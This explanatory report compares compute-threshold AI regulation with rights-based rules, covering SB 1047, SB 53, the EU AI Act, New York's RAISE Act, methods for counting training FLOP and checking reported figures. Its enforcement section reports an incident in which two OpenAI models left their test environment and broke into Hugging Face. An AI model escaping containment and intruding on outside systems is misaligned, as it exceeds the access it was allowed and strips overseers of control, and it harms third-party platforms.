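# Limiting computing power or protecting rights: two approaches to overseeing AI

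## The two approaches and how they came into conflict

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. One is to regulate by computing power, or "compute". A company that uses a great deal of it to build an AI system takes on extra duties, and under some recent proposals would have to stop at a set limit. The other is to regulate by what AI does to people, whatever the size of the system. This includes anti-discrimination rules for hiring software, copyright, privacy law and the right to sue after an injury. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on all kinds of AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

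### Training compute

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer (the company that builds the model) feeds it data, measures how far its output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a hundred million billion billion operations.

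This is a total number of operations, not a speed. The two are easy to confuse because engineers also rate computers in operations per second. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26.

Developers spend heavily on compute because more of it has tended to produce better models. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022, which relate a model's capability to its training compute, data and design. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic wrote this while arguing for American export controls on chips, so it had a reason to stress the importance of compute, but the industry's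 spending is consistent with the claim. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms build them.

This is convenient for a regulator because a handful of companies use a measurable resource, and they know roughly how much they will use before they start. Regulators can therefore use compute as a proxy for danger, which is harder to measure. The proxy is imperfect because a count of training operations leaves out inference compute, the operations needed to run a finished model. Some newer models give better answers when they have more inference compute.

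### Thresholds, caps and rules on use

Arguments about AI law often run together three kinds of rule that work quite differently.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which extra legal duties apply to a developer or model. It does not by itself forbid training above that amount. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a company may train a model with ten times as much compute, provided it meets the law's requirements, such as testing the model or reporting on it.

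A *compute cap* is a limit on how much computing power a company may use, either in total or for one purpose. If the cap for a training run is 10^26 FLOP, the run may not use more than that. A variant called an allocation cap limits only the share of a company's computing power that may go to making models more capable. The company may use the rest to serve customers.

A *use-based rule* applies according to what a system is used for, regardless of compute. A bank that screens loan applicants has the same obligations whether it uses a short formula or the largest model on the market. These obligations often fall on the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, whereas a compute threshold places obligations on the developer.

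A threshold can come close to a cap, depending on the duty it triggers. A company that has to publish a safety plan still decides whether to train the model, but if it needs a licence, a regulator decides and may refuse. People who support or oppose "compute regulation" should say which of these duties they mean.

### Four ways of protecting rights

A rights-based guardrail is a legal limit on AI that protects a right people hold. There are four main instruments.

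Some rules protect people's rights by setting conditions on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and policing. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

Copyright gives writers, artists and other owners control over the copying of their work. It is still unclear how far a developer may copy that work to train a model without permission or payment.

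Privacy law governs the personal information that AI systems take in and put out. Curl and Rozenshtein describe how Clearview AI scraped billions of images from the internet to build a facial recognition database, then agreed to a $50 million settlement after people sued under state privacy laws.

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer or deployer for compensation. These lawsuits don't require anyone to list dangerous systems in advance, but they can only begin after someone has been harmed.

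"Rights-based" is a broader label than "use-based". Curl and Rozenshtein leave copyright out of their survey, which covers harms from using AI, because copyright disputes over training arise from making it. Like a compute rule, copyright and parts of privacy law restrict developers while they are building a model, but they do so on behalf of the people whose work or data the developers took.

### What each side fears

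Supporters of compute thresholds worry mainly about large-scale catastrophe. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of the method from autumn 2024, concerns what it calls "anticipated" risks, which are abilities that models lack today but may soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. If those abilities appear first in the models with the most compute, it makes sense to test those models and spare the rest. Testing every new model would be slow and expensive, and small companies would suffer most.

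Supporters of rights-based rules worry mainly about harm to identifiable people, from systems of any size. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, Van der Geest (2025), from the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, points to the Dutch tax agency, whose simple fraud-detection algorithm led it to wrongly pursue low-income and minority families for benefits debts. The algorithm fell far below every compute threshold in use. Van der Geest also offers a hypothetical case in which a government office screens asylum claims with a small language model and refuses someone protection on opaque or biased grounds. The model is dangerous because its output is used to decide whether a person gets protection.

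These two fears are compatible, as the more careful writers on each side admit. Transformer grants that compute thresholds are poorly suited to addressing racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery, and Van der Geest would keep compute as one input among many. The two sides disagree about priority. Van der Geest thinks compute rules draw attention to speculative threats and away from harms that people already suffer. Supporters of compute rules reply that a law against mass-casualty events is of little use if legislators wait for the first one before passing it.

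### From the Blueprint to the first thresholds

In the United States, the rights-based approach was the first of the two to appear in a White House document. In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* set out five principles. People should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, and data privacy. They should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached its result, and they should be able, where appropriate, to opt out and reach a human being.

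The Blueprint covered any automated system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. This test of scope was close to the opposite of a compute threshold. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said it chose this test because technical capabilities and definitions change quickly, and less sophisticated tools can do the same harm. But the Blueprint was legally weak, because it gave nobody a right to enforce in court and a disclaimer at the front described it as non-binding and not US government policy.

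Compute thresholds followed in 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI set compliance requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. The European Union's AI Act adopted a threshold of 10^25. The US federal government had endorsed both approaches within about a year, and few people had to choose between them until California forced them to.

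### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the most prominent American attempt to write a compute threshold into statute. The Assembly passed it on August 28, 2024, and the Senate on August 29.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was "covered" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that further trained somebody else's covered model also came under the bill if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds changed only with inflation.

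The duties began before training. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other comparably grave harms counted too. A developer could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm.

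The fuller copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows how the state would have enforced this. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

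None of this capped computing power. In their *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it contained no licensing regime.

Opponents of the bill thought it regulated the wrong thing. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who co-founded the education company Coursera, argued in Time in August 2024 that legislators should regulate applications rather than technology. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter about an earlier version of the bill, Ng wrote that safety is a property of applications, not of models. Ng did support some regulation, and in a statement to the US Senate asked for safe medical devices and for underwriting software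 that does not discriminate.

Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected more to the bill's burden. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) predicted that the bill would harm small developers, universities and open-source software, which anyone may download and modify. She said it would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse and put a "kill switch" in every model over an "arbitrary threshold". She also said it would do nothing about bias or deepfakes.

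Li wrote on August 6, before the legislature settled the final text, and only part of the complaint applies to that text. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer itself controlled, so it did not cover a copy downloaded by a university. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee made the same point. Misuse by a stranger did not by itself make a developer liable under the bill; the Attorney General had to show that the developer had violated one of its duties. The central duty was reasonable care, which is much less than the guarantee that Ng said no developer could give. Marcus made similar arguments in his reply to Li, *Dear Fei-Fei*. Li was right about bias and deepfakes, however, because the definition of critical harm left them out.

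The final text still justified a narrower form of the open-source worry. A developer's tests had to consider what might happen after others modified the model, and the bill's definition of modification included removing safeguards. Ng had pointed out in his letter that there was no known way to prevent such removal once a model's weights are public. A company with a very capable open model might well have concluded that releasing it would be unlawful. Whether that is a defect of the bill or its purpose depends on how dangerous one thinks such a model would be.

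The motor comparison works when a separate manufacturer turns the component into a product and can be held responsible for that product. It works less well for a model that acts with little human oversight, because the harmful "application" may be something nobody designed.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2024), vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he framed the issue as whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks, and gave two main reasons for preferring risk. He argued that a law confined to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions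 or used sensitive data.

Both descriptions match the bill's text. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold each year, but the bill still would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train, because the $100 million minimum was fixed. Newsom's inference is weaker. The bill's duties expressly applied in addition to those under other laws, so California could have had SB 1047 alongside rules on high-risk uses, and Newsom had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks. The false sense of security is at least as much a reason to add to the bill as to reject it.

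Newsom agreed in the message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Fortune (2024) reported that he proposed a task force to work out new guardrails under Li, a vocal opponent of the bill whose AI startup had raised $230 million. A year later, California had a narrower law on frontier models, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### The question in autumn 2026

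Everyone in the SB 1047 fight assumed that companies would keep building larger models, and argued over which models deserved scrutiny and from whom. By September 2026 that assumption no longer held. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development. On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The bill would halt advanced development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. SB 1047's supporters had stressed that their bill did not require this kind of permission.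 *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were meanwhile urging the United Nations to act.

Limiting AI development does not have to mean limiting compute. Sanders and Casar, for example, would ban the precursors of superintelligence, which are abilities such as deceiving humans and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. But inspectors can count compute, and it soon returned to the discussion. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed capping the compute allocated to research into new capabilities at 15 percent. President Trump had already rejected the premise of such limits at the UN General Assembly in September, where he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

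## How a compute threshold works

The compute rules that governments have written into law so far are thresholds, not caps. To apply one, a developer estimates how many operations a training run will take and compares the total with the figure in the law. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which operations belong in the total is harder, and it is harder still for a regulator to find out whether the developer counted them honestly.

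### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

One method works from the model's design. For a standard "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the formula is

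C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (essentially the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

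In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took more compute because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission prefers compute to parameter count partly because compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data.

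Many recent models are not dense, meaning that each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, P in the formula must be the number of parameters used for each token.

The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, U is utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice), and L is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

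Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40 percent of it. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. The run passes the EU threshold on its 29th day. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to run the same chips for about 290 days, or use about 29,000 such chips for 100 days.

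The two methods should give roughly the same answer for the same run. Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 14.4 trillion tokens also takes about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, so those 10,000 chips could do it in about 100 days.

### What belongs in the total

Developers train a model in several stages. After the main run, called pre-training, they fine-tune the model on smaller, more specialised datasets, and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. They may also use other models to write some of the training text.

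The Commission's general rule is that a developer should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating any synthetic training data that is not publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging the weights of older ones, it has to count the compute that went into those too.

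A developer does not have to count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, or research that only taught its staff something. It also does not have to count the compute that went into a stronger "parent" model when it trains a new model on the parent's outputs, a process called distillation. A distilled model can therefore fall below the threshold even though its capabilities depend on a training run far above it.

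California's SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest academic defence of the method, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised lawmakers to count only pre-training. Both were then researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They noted that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring compute each time would be a burden. Lawmakers chose to include later training stages as well, which looks safer. Including them changes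 little if they are small, and a count of pre-training alone would miss a growing part of what makes a model capable if developers come to use much more compute for reinforcement learning.

The Commission has a rule of thumb that limits the burden on companies that modify somebody else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the model in the example above. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the Act treats the model as posing systemic risk, the company may use a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Few companies that adapt a large model for their own customers will come near either number.

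None of this gives an exact answer. The Commission accepts any method, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. A developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, above it. Heim and Koessler noted that there was no standard way to measure training compute, but they did not think the details critical, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30 percent error equals about ten weeks of growth.

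### The thresholds in law

Four instruments have established how compute thresholds usually work. All of them base their thresholds on the compute used to train a model, and none imposes duties based on how much compute the finished model uses when it runs.

| Instrument | Threshold | Whom it binds | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Companies developing such models | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
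| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based | A rebuttable presumption of "systemic risk"; notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
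| New York RAISE Act (2025, rewritten in 2026) | 10^26 operations | Developers of models built, deployed or operated in New York, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration open |

Executive Order 14110 required companies above the threshold only to report information. According to Heim and Koessler, they had to tell the government about ongoing or planned training, the measures protecting the model's weights, and the results of any "red-teaming", in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The order did not require red-teaming, but a company that reported doing none would have looked irresponsible, so the duty to report put pressure on companies to test.

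The main threshold was set for future models, and by July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model that reached it. One model had probably crossed the separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models, though Heim and Koessler were unsure whether that threshold made sense at all. Specialised biology tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so the rule would cover many more laboratories. The quality of the data also matters more to what these tools can do.

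The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast connections between the machines (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the example above, all running at peak speed. A developer could therefore have come to the government's attention because of its machines before it had trained anything large on them.

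The EU uses two compute thresholds. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can also generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models have duties on documentation and copyright. This threshold is only an indication, so a model built with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose. The AI Act sets the second threshold at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk.

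The developer should estimate its compute before pre-training begins, because by then it has already planned its use of chips. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. It reports the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures (3.5 × 10^25 in the example) and explains how it calculated it. If the estimate is under the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking the total compute used, including after release.

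A developer can argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the class, but it has to show, with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model is not among the most advanced. It may not argue that its safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of the developer's duties. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class.

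The European threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof more than it sets a boundary. This flexibility is useful because what counts as "most advanced" keeps changing, while the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. As ordinary models grow, more of them will cross it without being near the frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem for the Commission's research centre and, Ansari reports, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a later paper, still listed the threshold at 10^25 in September 2026. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) also argues that any threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it.

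California and New York define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't allow developers to rebut the classification or regulators to designate models below the threshold. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's threshold but imposed lighter duties, mostly to publish and report.

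According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers must explain in their published frameworks how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights, and govern internal use of their models. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) adds that the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. Lawmakers knew the compute threshold would not catch everything, and wrote in the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

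An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The test for a large developer is now annual revenue above $500 million, as in California.

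The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes several duties depend on that second test. Any developer above 10^26 must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and refrain from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Only large developers must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

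The duties can begin before a model exists, because the Act covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a model and intends to use enough compute to exceed the threshold. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum penalties in the attorney general's cases at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois follows in 2027 with its own law, SB 315, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

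### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for danger, since compute predicts a model's capabilities imperfectly and capabilities predict risk imperfectly. They argue that regulators should still use it as a first step, because someone has to decide early and with little effort which of the many models released each year deserve a close look.

Compute suits this purpose because a developer can easily calculate it before training from figures it already has. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release, so a rule based on either measure could not require a company to secure the model's weights against theft during training.

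Compute is also hard to game. A developer can often raise or lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing much else about the model. With a given design and training method, however, it can cut compute only by accepting a weaker model, which is also likely to be less dangerous. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. The distinction matters less to a regulator, because in either case a capable model falls below the threshold.

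In principle, outsiders can check how much compute a company used without learning its secrets. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can report this without seeing the training data or the model's design.

Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip rental and one of 10^26 about $70 million, using prices they called rather optimistic. But they cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, so more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold over time. The revenue test in California and New York is a sensible response, because a start-up that crosses 10^26 on borrowed money still avoids the heaviest duties. The EU's threshold has no such test.

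Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment. The test results should determine which safeguards a company needs, and the company should be able to drop any precaution that proves unnecessary. They compare this to American environmental regulation, where finding a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a fuller assessment of the site. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

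The state laws largely fit this model, but New York's legislature set only the first filter and left the second to the company. A large developer that passes 10^26 must define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain what it will do when a model reaches them.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, is sceptical of thresholds but calls the executive order's version a plausible first draft, because its purpose was to get a few large laboratories to talk to the government. It rejects compute thresholds for anything that imposes real costs on developers. Heim and Koessler would go further and use thresholds to trigger evaluations and risk assessments, which cost money. Both positions make the strength of a developer's duties depend on how good a measure compute is.

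Heim and Koessler also limit the role of compute thresholds in a way that supporters of rights-based rules could endorse. Bias in hiring, education or public services depends largely on how an organisation uses a model, so they want rules on those uses, where compute is usually irrelevant. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with a general-purpose model of any size, so they want rules on these problems to cover all such models. They think liability and criminal law should ignore compute altogether. In a complete system, they write, "most requirements should not hinge on the amount of training compute". On this view, Van der Geest's asylum office, with its small language model, is an objection to relying on a threshold alone, which Heim and Koessler don't propose.

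### Checking the numbers

For now, the company that built a model reports the compute figure used to decide whether it exceeds the threshold. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examined the EU's rules, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary system and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm reported compute or detect an undisclosed training run.

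A regulator can still ask for the figures behind both methods of counting and check whether they agree. Suppose the developer in the earlier example reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. If the Commission learned that 10,000 chips had worked on the model for 100 days, the reported total would imply a utilisation of about 10 percent. The Commission's examples assume 50 percent, so it would have reason to ask the developer to explain the difference. But this check depends on honest records of what the chips were doing. Testing the finished model would not confirm the total either, because the weights show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens its developer used to train it.

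Ansari reviews several sources of evidence that do not depend on the developer's word:

- Cloud companies' billing records already show chip-hours and types of chip. They do not cover a developer's own data centres, and no one provider sees the whole of a run that a developer splits between several.
- Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against a company that is trying to disguise its work.
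- Electricity consumption reveals a large cluster, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.
- Identity checks on cloud customers would show who is renting large amounts of computing power, although a customer can spread its orders across companies or countries.
- Meters built into the chips could count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, not for resisting tampering. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters and four more years to deploy them widely.

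Relying on self-reporting is probably less of a problem for the best-known developers than it first appears. They are widely known to train very large models, and the New York legislature noted in the RAISE Act that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Reporting a false compute figure would gain them little and could harm them greatly if an employee came forward. The weakness is more serious for a company just under the threshold, and for a model that a company keeps for its own use, because outsiders may not know that the model exists.

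After a developer crosses the threshold, regulators still depend on what it reports, including its risk assessments and accidents. The EU now has stronger tools to address this than any American state. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

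The Commission's AI Office took its first formal step on August 24, when it sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler, who wrote it and whose law firm represents such developers in the EU, took the requests as a sign that the cooperative period was over. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may prove as useful as any technical check. The office has a modest capacity to test models itself. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36.

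An incident in July showed the risk of a regulator waiting for companies to report. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Act's duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not enforce it until weeks later.

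## How well training compute tracks capability and danger

A compute threshold is useful only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Researchers have measured the first relationship many times, and it is strong among the most advanced models and much weaker below them, but support for the second comes mostly from argument.

### From compute to capability

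*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how far training compute explains scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and controls for each model's release date and developer. The paper estimates that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, which would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

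Compute explains about a third of the differences in score across all 809 models, and a little under half among models from ten major developers. It explains far more of the performance of the top models. Compute accounts for an estimated 77 percent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end of the period. The compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over that time, which outweighed every other source of improvement.

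This favours thresholds, because regulators use them to find the models at the top. But efficiency varies widely between individual models. Even after allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If the same spread held near the legal thresholds, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP could match an inefficient one trained with 10^26.

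Other studies also link training compute to capability. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked the estimates against later models. The error stayed below 2 percent on four of six tests, but in mathematics the best attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the length of the tasks that models could complete rose steadily with training compute.

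When a developer does not disclose enough to calculate a model's training compute, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. For models whose true compute Epoch knew, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute and capability are therefore closely related, but the relationship is too loose to be very informative about a model just above or just below a compute threshold.

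### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Because of this trend, usually called algorithmic progress, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability every year.

By the conventional estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. This estimate comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's result as 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate and two others, all between six and eight months.

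If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months, or 3.32 halvings. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2024 would take 10^25 FLOP by April 2026.

More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, including training after the main run, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reached its 60-fold figure by weighting different levels of capability by judgement. The median across those levels was sixteenfold.

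| Rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 40 months |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 7 months |
| MIRI, headline | 60-fold | 7 months |

The rate at which training requirements fall affects which models the thresholds cover. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to reach the same capability halves every eight months, a developer in December 2026 could match Grok-3 with about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold but above the European one. If it falls tenfold a year, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough, which is below both thresholds.

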